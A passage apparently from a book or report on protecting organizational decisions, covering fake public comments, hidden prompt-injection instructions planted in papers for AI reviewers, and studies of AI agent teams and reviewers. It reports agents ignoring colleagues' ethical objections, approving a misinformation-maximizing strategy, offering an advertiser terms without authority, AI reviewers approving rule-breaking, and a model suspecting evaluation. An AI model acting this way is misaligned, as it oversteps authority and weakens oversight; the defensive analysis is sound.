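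A large volume of letters can distort a decision by making a view look more popular than it is. It can also keep staff from reading the letters that matter, even if nobody at the agency believes the campaign's letters. Suppose an agency has time to read 100 letters closely, and ten of the letters it receives contain evidence that should change the decision. If 200 letters arrive and staff pick at random, they will read about five of the ten. If a campaign adds 19,800 more, there is a 95% chance that they will read none of the ten.

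Bulk comments can also come from real people. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that takes one citizen's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review.

An overloaded agency uses a filter, such as a keyword search or an AI system, which becomes an information bottleneck. Stephen Lee's August report for Bloomberg Environment, excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), gives two examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. These tools can distort comments in the same ways as any AI summary. Sorting by opinion also makes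 it easy to count supporters and overlook their reasons, although US law requires agencies to reach reasoned decisions.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies more to reach customers at faster speeds. The commission received more than 22 million comments, a record. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

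Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. It hired six lead generators, marketing companies that collect people's details, to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. But nearly all of the lead generators "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021).

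According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but criticized them for ignoring warning signs. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. New York penalized three more companies in 2023. The Independent reports that two had each independently invented responses for 1.5 million people. Anyone who buys public support from a contractor should therefore check a sample of it before passing it on.

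Fake comments came from both sides (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). One college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names in favor of keeping the rules. The two sides had roughly similar numbers of fakes, so a count of all 22 million comments would have been a very poor measure of public opinion.

The fraud was fairly easy to suspect, because so many messages repeated the same wording and real people found their names on opinions they didn't hold. Establishing who was responsible took much longer. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* recalls that the outlet published its own investigation in 2019, but the attorney general could also demand the companies' internal records. The attorney general's report came out more than three years after the FCC repealed the rules.

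The comments probably didn't cause the repeal, since the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favored it. The attorney general concluded that many of them gave the commission "cover". False support can also help officials defend a decision they already want to make.

### Machine-written letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, could write letters that passed as the work of ordinary constituents. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write its own.

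Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the other half. In an article for Brookings, they report that the response rates differed by only about two percentage points overall and did not differ on three of the six issues.

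None of the emails came from a real constituent, and the legislators' offices failed to spot this in the students' letters too. A reply shows only that an office thought a letter deserved an answer, not that the letter changed anyone's vote. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved so much since GPT-3 that whatever gave some of its letters away in 2020 has probably disappeared.

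In Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, Kreps pointed out that repeated wording had exposed the FCC comments, but that a language model can write every message differently.

### The campaign against Southern California's clean-air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, which it rejected by seven votes to five.

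A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

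The reprint's headline overstates the evidence. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. The air district has not established that AI wrote the emails.

Staff were also suspicious because several messages came from one CiviClick address but carried different people's names, and one message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. The agency contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

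With a sample this small, three out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five people who replied were typical. They may not have been typical, because someone who has just learned of a forgery has a stronger reason to reply. Among the 172, the number of people who had not agreed to their letters could be anywhere from three to 170. The agency was right to say it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion.

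It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the decision. Klink said the emails made a "massive difference", but that was in a sponsored article promoting the campaign. The board was also under other pressure, and much of the opposition was clearly real, whoever wrote the emails. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments (by Klink's count) opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

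In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rules and sent the letter. That same month, Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun.

The officials also asked about a much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where air regulators were considering phasing out gas water heaters. A coalition organized by the Bay Area Council, a business group, used a platform called Speak4 to email members of the air district's board. At least ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. In the spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, though the timing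 can't show that the emails caused the delay. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not say what the money was for.

Campaigners obtained only 85 of these emails, but a few dozen letters can look like a popular movement to a board member who rarely hears from the public. The emails also went privately to board members, as Sierra Club (2026) points out, so neighbors and opponents could not recognize a name and ask about it. A board can fix this by publishing everything it receives about a pending decision, without the senders' contact details.

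SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes similar campaigns elsewhere, in which officials in several American communities faced apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some overworked reviewers have an AI system read the papers for them. An author can then try to influence the AI system instead of the reviewer.

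In July 2025 an audit found 18 papers, posted online before formal publication, that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or tiny text that a human reader would miss. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the instructions by purpose. Ten papers asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept the paper, two asked for both, and three specified in detail what the review should praise. As with fraud records, these cases show that people have tried this, but they can't be used to work out how often it happens.

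*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that in controlled studies the instructions raised AI reviewers' ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses they mentioned. Some models remained highly vulnerable, while others resisted much better.

Two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, have responded with new rules. ICML declared in July 2025 that hiding such instructions was scientific misconduct. ICLR's rules for its 2026 meeting treated it as attempted collusion and required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models. In 2026 ICML also put hidden text in the papers it sent to reviewers and caught some who had used AI after agreeing not to. It rejected hundreds of papers that those reviewers had submitted.

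An organization can stop the crudest version by giving its AI system only what a person would see on the page. The hospital group could do this with suppliers' bids. But ordinary-looking text can also sway an AI reviewer. The same survey cites work in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. It also cites an experiment in which papers by AI agents, with no real research behind them, received favorable reviews. A conference can't reasonably forbid authors to polish their writing, so it needs a human reviewer to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

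### Do officials weigh arguments or count letters?

Agencies can reply that fake support is harmless, because a consultation is not a vote. One letter with good measurements should outweigh 10,000 letters without any. A false majority would not sway officials who followed this rule strictly, though they could still miss the good letter among the 10,000.

The rule fits expert staff better than elected officials, who have a legitimate interest in how many people want something. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that the effort of commenting used to show how much people cared, and that AI can reduce this effort to zero. The South Coast board includes elected members, and its insiders thought the emails had influenced the vote. But the FCC's majority would probably have repealed its rules whatever the comments contained. These cases are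 too few to show how much the number of comments usually matters, but they suggest that it can.

Letters are a poor measure of public opinion even when they are all genuine, because people choose whether to send them. If each of the South Coast emails had come from a different resident, the senders would have made up about 0.1% of the population. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would measure support to within about three percentage points, and a campaign couldn't change the result by sending more letters. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks could run such a survey and use the comments to find facts and arguments.

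### Protecting a consultation

Suppose the hospital group proposes to close a night clinic and receives 6,000 comments, most of them opposing the closure. It has four main defenses, and each helps it answer a different question.

| Defense | What it can establish | Burden on honest participants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact a random sample of senders | Whether named people agreed to their comments | A short call or message for a few | Most people may not reply |
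| Check every sender's identity | Whether a real person is taking part | Extra steps and loss of privacy for everyone | It discourages some people |
| Group near-duplicates | How many different texts arrived | None, if the group keeps every comment | AI can vary the wording |
| Have people read a random sample | Whether an AI summary reflects the comments | None | It will probably miss a rare but important point |

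**Contacting senders** works only if enough of them answer. Suppose the group contacts 200 people, 120 reply, and 12 of those deny writing the comment. Between 6% and 46% of the sampled comments are then false, depending on how many of the 80 people who didn't reply would also have denied writing theirs. That range is wide, but far more useful than the result in Southern California. The group should call within days, while people still remember what they sent. It should use contact details from a public directory where possible, because whoever invents a comment can also supply an email address they control.

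Simply replying to a message can help reveal whether the named sender wrote it. Takemura recounts that two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick faces questions about that campaign too.

**Identity checks** can exclude the people an organization most needs to hear from. The planner Kelly Hickler told Planning Magazine that online comments make it easier for carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to take part. Some of them may not comment if they have to prove their identity, because they fear a data leak. If 1,500 honest people would have commented and a check deters a fifth of them, the hospital group loses 300 comments, probably including many from people who use a clinic at night.

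Hickler suggests asking only for a ZIP code. That is easy for participants, but a company with a marketing database may already know everyone's ZIP code. A stronger check is to email senders a link they must click before their comment counts, because someone who borrows a real person's name and address usually can't open that person's inbox. This won't stop someone who invents people and creates new email accounts for them.

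Some agencies are considering systems to screen out text that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This seems a poor test because it could exclude genuine participants, such as a night-shift cleaner who uses a chatbot to write clearer English, and let through forged letters that a person typed.

A new California law, SB 1159, makes a better distinction by excluding AI systems from the meaning of "person" in several laws on public participation and access to records. The legislature passed it 37–0 and 74–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026), and it became law on September 30, according to GovBuddy (2026). An analysis for the California State Assembly proposed amendments to preserve people's right to use AI for their own comments. Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill raised barriers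 without doing much about fraud. They have a point, because even if an agency knows it can ignore a machine's comment, it still has to identify one submitted under a resident's name.

**Grouping near-duplicates** saves the most reading. If 4,500 of the 6,000 comments follow 12 templates, staff can read the 12, check what individual senders added, and spend most of their time on the other 1,500. They should keep the copies, because thousands of real people may have signed the same form letter. When AI has varied the wording, staff can group comments by argument instead, and look for shared sending addresses or many messages sent within a few minutes.

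**Reading a random sample** of the comments can check any AI summary. At three minutes each, 300 comments take 15 hours. If a fifth of them mention transport and the summary doesn't, the summary is inadequate. But each comment has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the group needs another way to find rare evidence. The comment form could ask whether the sender is reporting a specific fact that the group may not know, and a person could read all of those answers after grouping the duplicates.

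One such answer might be that the last bus to the nearest other clinic leaves at 9 p.m. The group can check that against the timetable without knowing who sent the answer or whether AI helped write it.

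## Using AI agents as staff and reviewers

So far the hospital group has had one AI agent, which gathers bids, writes comparisons and places small orders. Suppose it adds three more: one to check the comparisons, one to email suppliers and one to review payments. At some steps on the decision path, one agent now proposes something and another approves it, with no person looking at the work in between. If all four agents run on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

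*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares teams of AI agents to an employer and employees. A supervising agent receives reports from the agents below it, but usually doesn't see everything they read or how they reached their answers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a similar gap in information gives the subordinate real authority over the boss's decisions. This gap can now exist between two AI agents, where no manager is likely to notice it.

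### Teams of agents that neglect the whole task

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same work to teams of AI agents and to a single agent running on the same model. In ten tasks based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, the agents acted as consultants to a business that had a profitable but harmful option. In two others, they wrote software. One program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other recommended news articles from a set in which misinformation attracted the most views.

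With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more of the work, which raised their ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained with refusals excluded. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals blind also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

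The agents' messages suggest how this happened. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, did it without considering the harm. When an agent raised an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method, but it approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

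The gap varied a lot between models. It almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5 on the consulting and sepsis tasks, but didn't shrink on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing five Claude models. In their version of the sepsis task, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The finished program had to sort 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because spending $4,000 to treat each of the 27 patients needed to reach 95%, and $500 to discharge each of the other 73, averages $1,445 per patient. The results therefore showed which goal the agents sacrificed.

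Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. An organization therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

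Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did. These three behaviors statistically explained 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some teams. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to name one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it. Either step alone gave uneven results, but the two together brought the sepsis teams back to the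 single agent's range and most of the news teams to within a few points of it.

Because the same model worked alone and in teams, these experiments are good evidence that the way agents divide work can change the outcome. They can't show how often real teams of agents do harm, since the researchers chose tasks where safety conflicted with making money, and no person checked the work as it was being done. All the agents in the second study were also cooperating. Nobody tested a safety lead that an outsider had altered, which would be especially dangerous because it could change the other agents' work.

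### Promises the agent had no right to make

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary office work. Each agent spent a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, handling email, chat and calendars while other AI models played its colleagues. The 100 tasks included 566 specific checks on what the agent had to do or avoid doing. The researchers tested 11 leading models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran every task three times.

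On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which they could meet using only what they had been given. They passed 69.7% of the organizational checks, where the right action depended on someone else's authority, interests or knowledge. They passed only 61.3% of the organizational checks that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence.

In one task, the agent acted as the programming director of a television station and had to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule and informed the right people. But in two of its three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those two, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

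GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort, was the best agent in the test. It solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all three. The lower figure is more useful to an employer, because an agent gets only one attempt at each day's work.

More reasoning led to 30% fewer failures by the agents to do something they should have done, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. A model's general capability was a poor predictor of whether it would keep information confidential, although it predicted performance on the other checks well.

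People did not clearly do better than the agents. On 27 of the tasks, professionals did the agent's job for 186 simulated workdays, with an AI assistant on 126 of them. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on organizational checks other than discretion. On discretion and fairness, the agent led by one point, with a 95% interval from 11 points behind to 15 ahead, so the two were about level. The comparison favored the agents because the people were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. An experienced employee who knows what the sales manager would object to might do much better.

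The experiment gives good evidence about which parts of office work are hardest for agents, since every model at every effort level did worse on the organizational checks. It gives weaker evidence about how often agents would overstep in a real office, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, and simulated colleagues may be more patient or cooperative than real ones.

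Barres and colleagues also found that AI reviewers often let agents' failures through. They had five of the models read records of finished workdays and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed at least one check. In 39% of the lapses they let through, they described the act that broke the rule and approved of it. All 30 readings of the two failed days at the television station were favorable.

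An AI reviewer did far better when it had the written checks. On checks that two people had also graded and discussed, it agreed with their joint verdict 97.8% of the time. Asking a reviewer whether the work looks good is therefore a weak safeguard. The hospital group should instead list what its purchasing agent may not decide, promise or disclose, and have the reviewer check the work against each item separately.

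### Reviewers chosen for their trust in AI

An organization might weaken its own scrutiny by using AI to choose the people who carry it out. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 resumes to express different attitudes to AI, leaving the qualifications unchanged. Seven AI models compared the versions, and all of them preferred candidates who trusted AI to candidates who knew AI well but stressed verification and human oversight. The trusting version's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 42 to 81 percentage points.

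The researchers next used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to simulate company boards. Every member of a board had the same attitude to AI, and every board received the same AI-written analysis of each proposal. The flawed proposals were persuasive, but each contained one fatal error that a careful reader could find in the text, such as contradictory figures.

| Attitude of the simulated board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
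|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Uses AI, without expressing trust or distrust | 100% | 77.0% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Skeptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

This result doesn't establish how real directors would behave. The instructions for the skeptical members emphasized verification, which accounts for part of the result, and a person can be enthusiastic about AI and still read carefully. The researchers also assembled the boards themselves, so they didn't show that biased hiring would produce such a board. When they compared different candidates instead of two versions of the same one, attitude had a limited effect compared with differences in qualifications.

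The simulation provides better evidence about AI reviewers, because its reviewers were AI. The same model caught most of the flawed proposals when its instructions told it to be skeptical, but very few when they set a different attitude. The skeptical version still approved nearly all the sound proposals. The hospital group could test similar instructions on old proposals whose flaws it already knows, though even a skeptical reviewer will miss flaws that can't be detected from the file.

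Mao and colleagues had a model score job candidates' skills, impact and professionalism separately and leave their attitude to AI out of the total. This reduced GPT-4o's preference for candidates who trust AI over skeptical ones from 81 points to 54. A person should still read the applications for any job that involves checking AI.

### How often models make the same mistake

How well a second model catches the first one's errors depends on how often both make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

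Newer measurements are no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

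*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models to choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between the models' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means they always coincide. The average was 0.40 for models from the same company and 0.42 for models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a larger difference among models that anyone can download and run. They used signals inside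 the models instead of written answers, and found a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families.

These figures fit into the common-source formula for approval chains. If two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of bad proposals, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss a bad proposal with probability

*F* = *p*² + *ρ·p*·(1 − *p*)

The approval-chain formula gives the same answer if the chance of a shared failure is *c* = *ρp* / (1 − *p* + *ρp*). The table shows the results when each reviewer misses 20% of bad proposals.

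| Two AI reviewers | *ρ* | *c* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, same company | 0.40 | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| Leading models, different companies | 0.42 | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Open models, same family | 0.36 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| Open models, different families | 0.26 | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 0% | 4.0% |

In each case the second reviewer roughly halves the number of bad proposals that get through, which may well be worth its small cost. Buying the second reviewer from a different company adds little. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. By one method, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. By another, it was 8.4% and 8.9%. A model from a different family may make more errors overall, which can cancel the benefit of its errors being different.

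A leading model and a much smaller one would both be wrong about as often as two leading models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading and small models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, against 89% for the leading ones. At those rates, both members of a mixed pair would be wrong about 5% of the time. The small model would also object to a lot of good work.

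All these tests measured unintentional mistakes on short questions. Deliberate manipulation could make shared failures more common than the table suggests, for example if a forged certificate fools several models, or less common, for example if only one company's model has a backdoor.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) both attribute the theft to North Korean hackers.

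The hackers who attacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spent months preparing a theft that took minutes. Binance's investigation found that the breach began in June and spread during September and October, until it exposed the systems of staff who develop the wallets that hold the exchange's cryptocurrency (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). The hackers used a sham job interview to get into an engineer's computer, and they also used a developer tool they had tampered with and one of Binance's own AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). They got further into Binance's systems by using software the company had brought in to help its staff.

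The hijacked AI tool may be the only new element in the attack. Fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique, as The Straits Times notes, and the Bangladesh Bank thieves also got into their target's network long before they stole anything.

The Binance theft was mostly a break-in and only partly manipulation, and the account of it comes from a company with reason to stress how elaborate the attack was. It is still a useful warning about involving AI agents in decisions, because anyone who takes over an agent gains its access to the organization's systems and perhaps the trust staff place in its messages.

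Binance responded by rebuilding systems and retiring the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). An organization can do part of this work before an attack by asking what a hijacker could do with each agent in a day. The hospital group's ordering agent normally spends about $4,100 a day. If it can place any number of orders below $10,000, a hijacker could place 500 in an afternoon and commit the group to spending nearly $5 million. A $10,000 limit on total daily spending would rarely delay a real order, and would keep the loss to a few days' normal spending even if nobody noticed the hijacking until the next morning.

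### The case for AI reviewers

Despite these weaknesses, AI reviewers can do some work that people can't. They can read every document in a file without getting tired or bored. This should help them catch rare faults that people often miss, such as one wrong invoice among 100. They can also be more consistent than people. When Barres and colleagues had their AI grader judge the same workdays three times, it gave the same verdict on 98.1% of them.

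An AI reviewer could help a person find many more errors in the same amount of time. Suppose 60 of the hospital group's 6,000 small reorders have a wrong price. If a person checks a random 300 of them at five minutes each, the work takes 25 hours and finds about three of the errors. Now suppose an AI reviewer compares all 6,000 with the contracts, catching 90% of the wrong prices and wrongly flagging 2% of the right ones. It flags 54 real errors and about 119 false ones, and a person can check all of these in about 14 hours. That leaves time to check another 100 or so orders that the AI reviewer passed, in case it consistently misses some kinds of error.

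An AI reviewer's judgment is also easier to keep separate from the proposer's. In double checks, nurses often told the second nurse what dose to expect, but a reviewing agent sees only the files and messages that its software supplies. The hospital group can give it the bids without the first agent's comparison, then show it that comparison after recording its conclusions.

People may also review better with AI than without it. In the workday experiment, professionals working alone met 39.6% of the checks, and an AI assistant raised that by about 20 percentage points. But they could come to rely on the assistant and stop looking for themselves, which would effectively leave the hospital group with one reviewer instead of two.

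### Dividing rights between people and agents

The hospital group can now decide what each agent may do. The safest policy is to let agents prepare and check work freely, but not let them take actions that are hard to undo.

| Right | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, gather bids and write drafts | AI agent | People can correct mistakes before anyone acts on them |
| Check work against a written list | A separate AI agent | It can cover every case |
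| Put a payment on hold | AI agent or person | A mistaken hold usually costs only a short delay |
| Offer terms or disclose information to outsiders | A person, or an agent with approval for that message | Nobody can take back what a supplier has read |
| Approve a contract or new bank details | A person with outside evidence | The loss may be permanent |
| Change an agent's instructions, permissions or reviewer | A person outside the purchasing team | The change could affect every later decision |
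| Edit or delete the record | Nobody on the decision path | Investigators need it intact |

The software should enforce these limits wherever possible. A written instruction not to make promises depends on the agent's restraint, and in the workday experiment restraint was the agents' weakest area and improved least with more reasoning. The group could instead hold the agent's emails to suppliers until a purchasing officer releases them. If the agent writes 20 emails a day and each takes a minute to check, the officer would spend 20 minutes a day on this. Routine questions about delivery times could go out automatically from a fixed template.

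The choice of reviewer should depend on what might be wrong. A second agent running on the same model is good enough for finding missing pages or incorrect sums if it works from the original documents. When someone might have altered the first model, it is worth paying for a model from another company, and a different employee should control its instructions. With either model, the organization still needs evidence from outside the file. A person should decide whether to share a confidence, favor one department over another or accept a risk to patients.

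**Responsibility** for the finished decision should rest with a named person, such as the head of purchasing. That person needs time to read the file, access to the original bids and the power to stop the purchase. Without these, the head of purchasing would have formal authority over the agents but very little real control. Following Srinivasan and colleagues' results, the group could also write down what a safe purchase requires and make one agent responsible for checking all of it, including other agents' work. It should limit that agent to reporting problems and putting the purchase on hold, because a hijacker could misuse the power to rewrite everyone's work.

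**The record** has to let somebody reconstruct the decision without relying on an agent's memory of it. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that organizations should specify what evidence and uncertainty must accompany an agent's output, what permissions the agent has, which traces to keep and where human judgment is mandatory. For the supply contract, the record should contain:

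- the exact request to each agent, since its wording can change the conclusion, and the name and version of the model
- the documents each agent opened, in their original form
- every message between agents, including objections that the others ignored
- every action in the purchasing and email systems, with its time
- the name of each person who approved, held or overruled something, and the evidence they used

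The file can also include an agent's explanation, but this can't replace the log of actions. Rauba and colleagues point out that agents typically produce such explanations after the fact, so the explanations may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

The messages between agents are the easiest records to leave out, because the finished comparison seems to make them unnecessary. Suppose the reviewing agent objects that nobody has confirmed the new supplier's delivery figures, and the agent writing the comparison then stops sending it drafts. If the group keeps only the final documents, the committee won't see the objection. But if the messages are kept and the head of purchasing reads them before the vote, someone can still phone the supplier's customers to check the figures.

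## Testing the defenses, detecting distortion and responding

The hospital group now has callbacks, separate sources, exception logs and limits on its AI agents, but it doesn't know whether they work. Records showing that staff followed a procedure are weak evidence that the procedure works, as the nurses' double checks showed. The group will learn more by putting a known error on a decision path and seeing whether anyone stops it.

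### Planting errors on purpose

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress and sometimes tests them this way. It invented people and applied in their names for subsidized health insurance through the federal marketplace. All four of its fictitious applicants for 2024 got coverage. It invented 20 more for 2025, and Healthcare Dive reports that the marketplace approved 19 of them. In September 2025, 18 still had coverage, with subsidies totaling about $10,000 a month.

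In some of the 2024 cases, the marketplace asked for documents to support a Social Security number, citizenship or income. GAO sent none and got the coverage anyway. Asking for evidence gives little protection if the application is approved without it. Société Générale similarly gained little from alerts that staff closed without outside evidence.

The hospital group could start with three kinds of error.

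| Planted error | Who should catch it | How the group prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| A briefing says that a bidder made 460 deliveries on time, but the bid says 406 | The committee member who compares the briefing with the bids | The organizer corrects the figure before the vote |
| An email asks a clerk to pay an existing supplier at a new bank account | The clerk who calls the number on file | The hospital group owns the new account, and the supplier has agreed to the test |
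| A ballot leaves out the option of keeping the current supplier | Any committee member who remembers the published list | The organizer restores the option before anyone votes |

The chief executive should authorize the exercise in writing, and at least two people should know the full plan so that any of them can stop it. They should keep the plan out of any folder an AI agent can read. If nobody notices a planted error, the organizer has to step in before anyone acts on it in a way that is hard to undo. Some errors are too dangerous to plant, such as a false sterility certificate for gowns already in use.

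Staff should know that the group runs such exercises, but not when. The organizer should report results by procedure, not by name, because clerks who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, including those made outside exercises. The exercise shouldn't exploit people's private worries. A fake notice about layoffs might fool many of them, but it would damage their trust in the group more than the result could justify.

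People miss more errors when errors are rare, so sending 20 false requests in one week would make the clerks look better at catching them than they are. Spreading the requests over a year among several hundred genuine ones gives a fairer test.

The organizer should record whether staff caught each error, where they caught it, how long it took, and how often they stopped something genuine. Suppose the group plants 20 false changes of bank details among 400 genuine ones. The first clerk stops 12 (60%), the second stops six of the remaining eight (75%), and two get through, so together the clerks catch 90%. An error that they catch after the money would have left counts as a miss.

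If the clerks also hold eight of the 400 genuine requests, their false alarm rate is 2%. At the same rates, in an ordinary year with two fraudulent requests, they would raise about eight false alarms and catch fewer than two frauds. Managers should know this in advance, or they may conclude that the clerks are overcautious.

The group can test its AI reviewers with the same errors, but an AI system may recognize a test. Lynch and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes simulations in which an agent could sabotage a research project. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. Planted errors should therefore look like ordinary work and arrive through the usual channels in the usual format.

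### What a small test can prove

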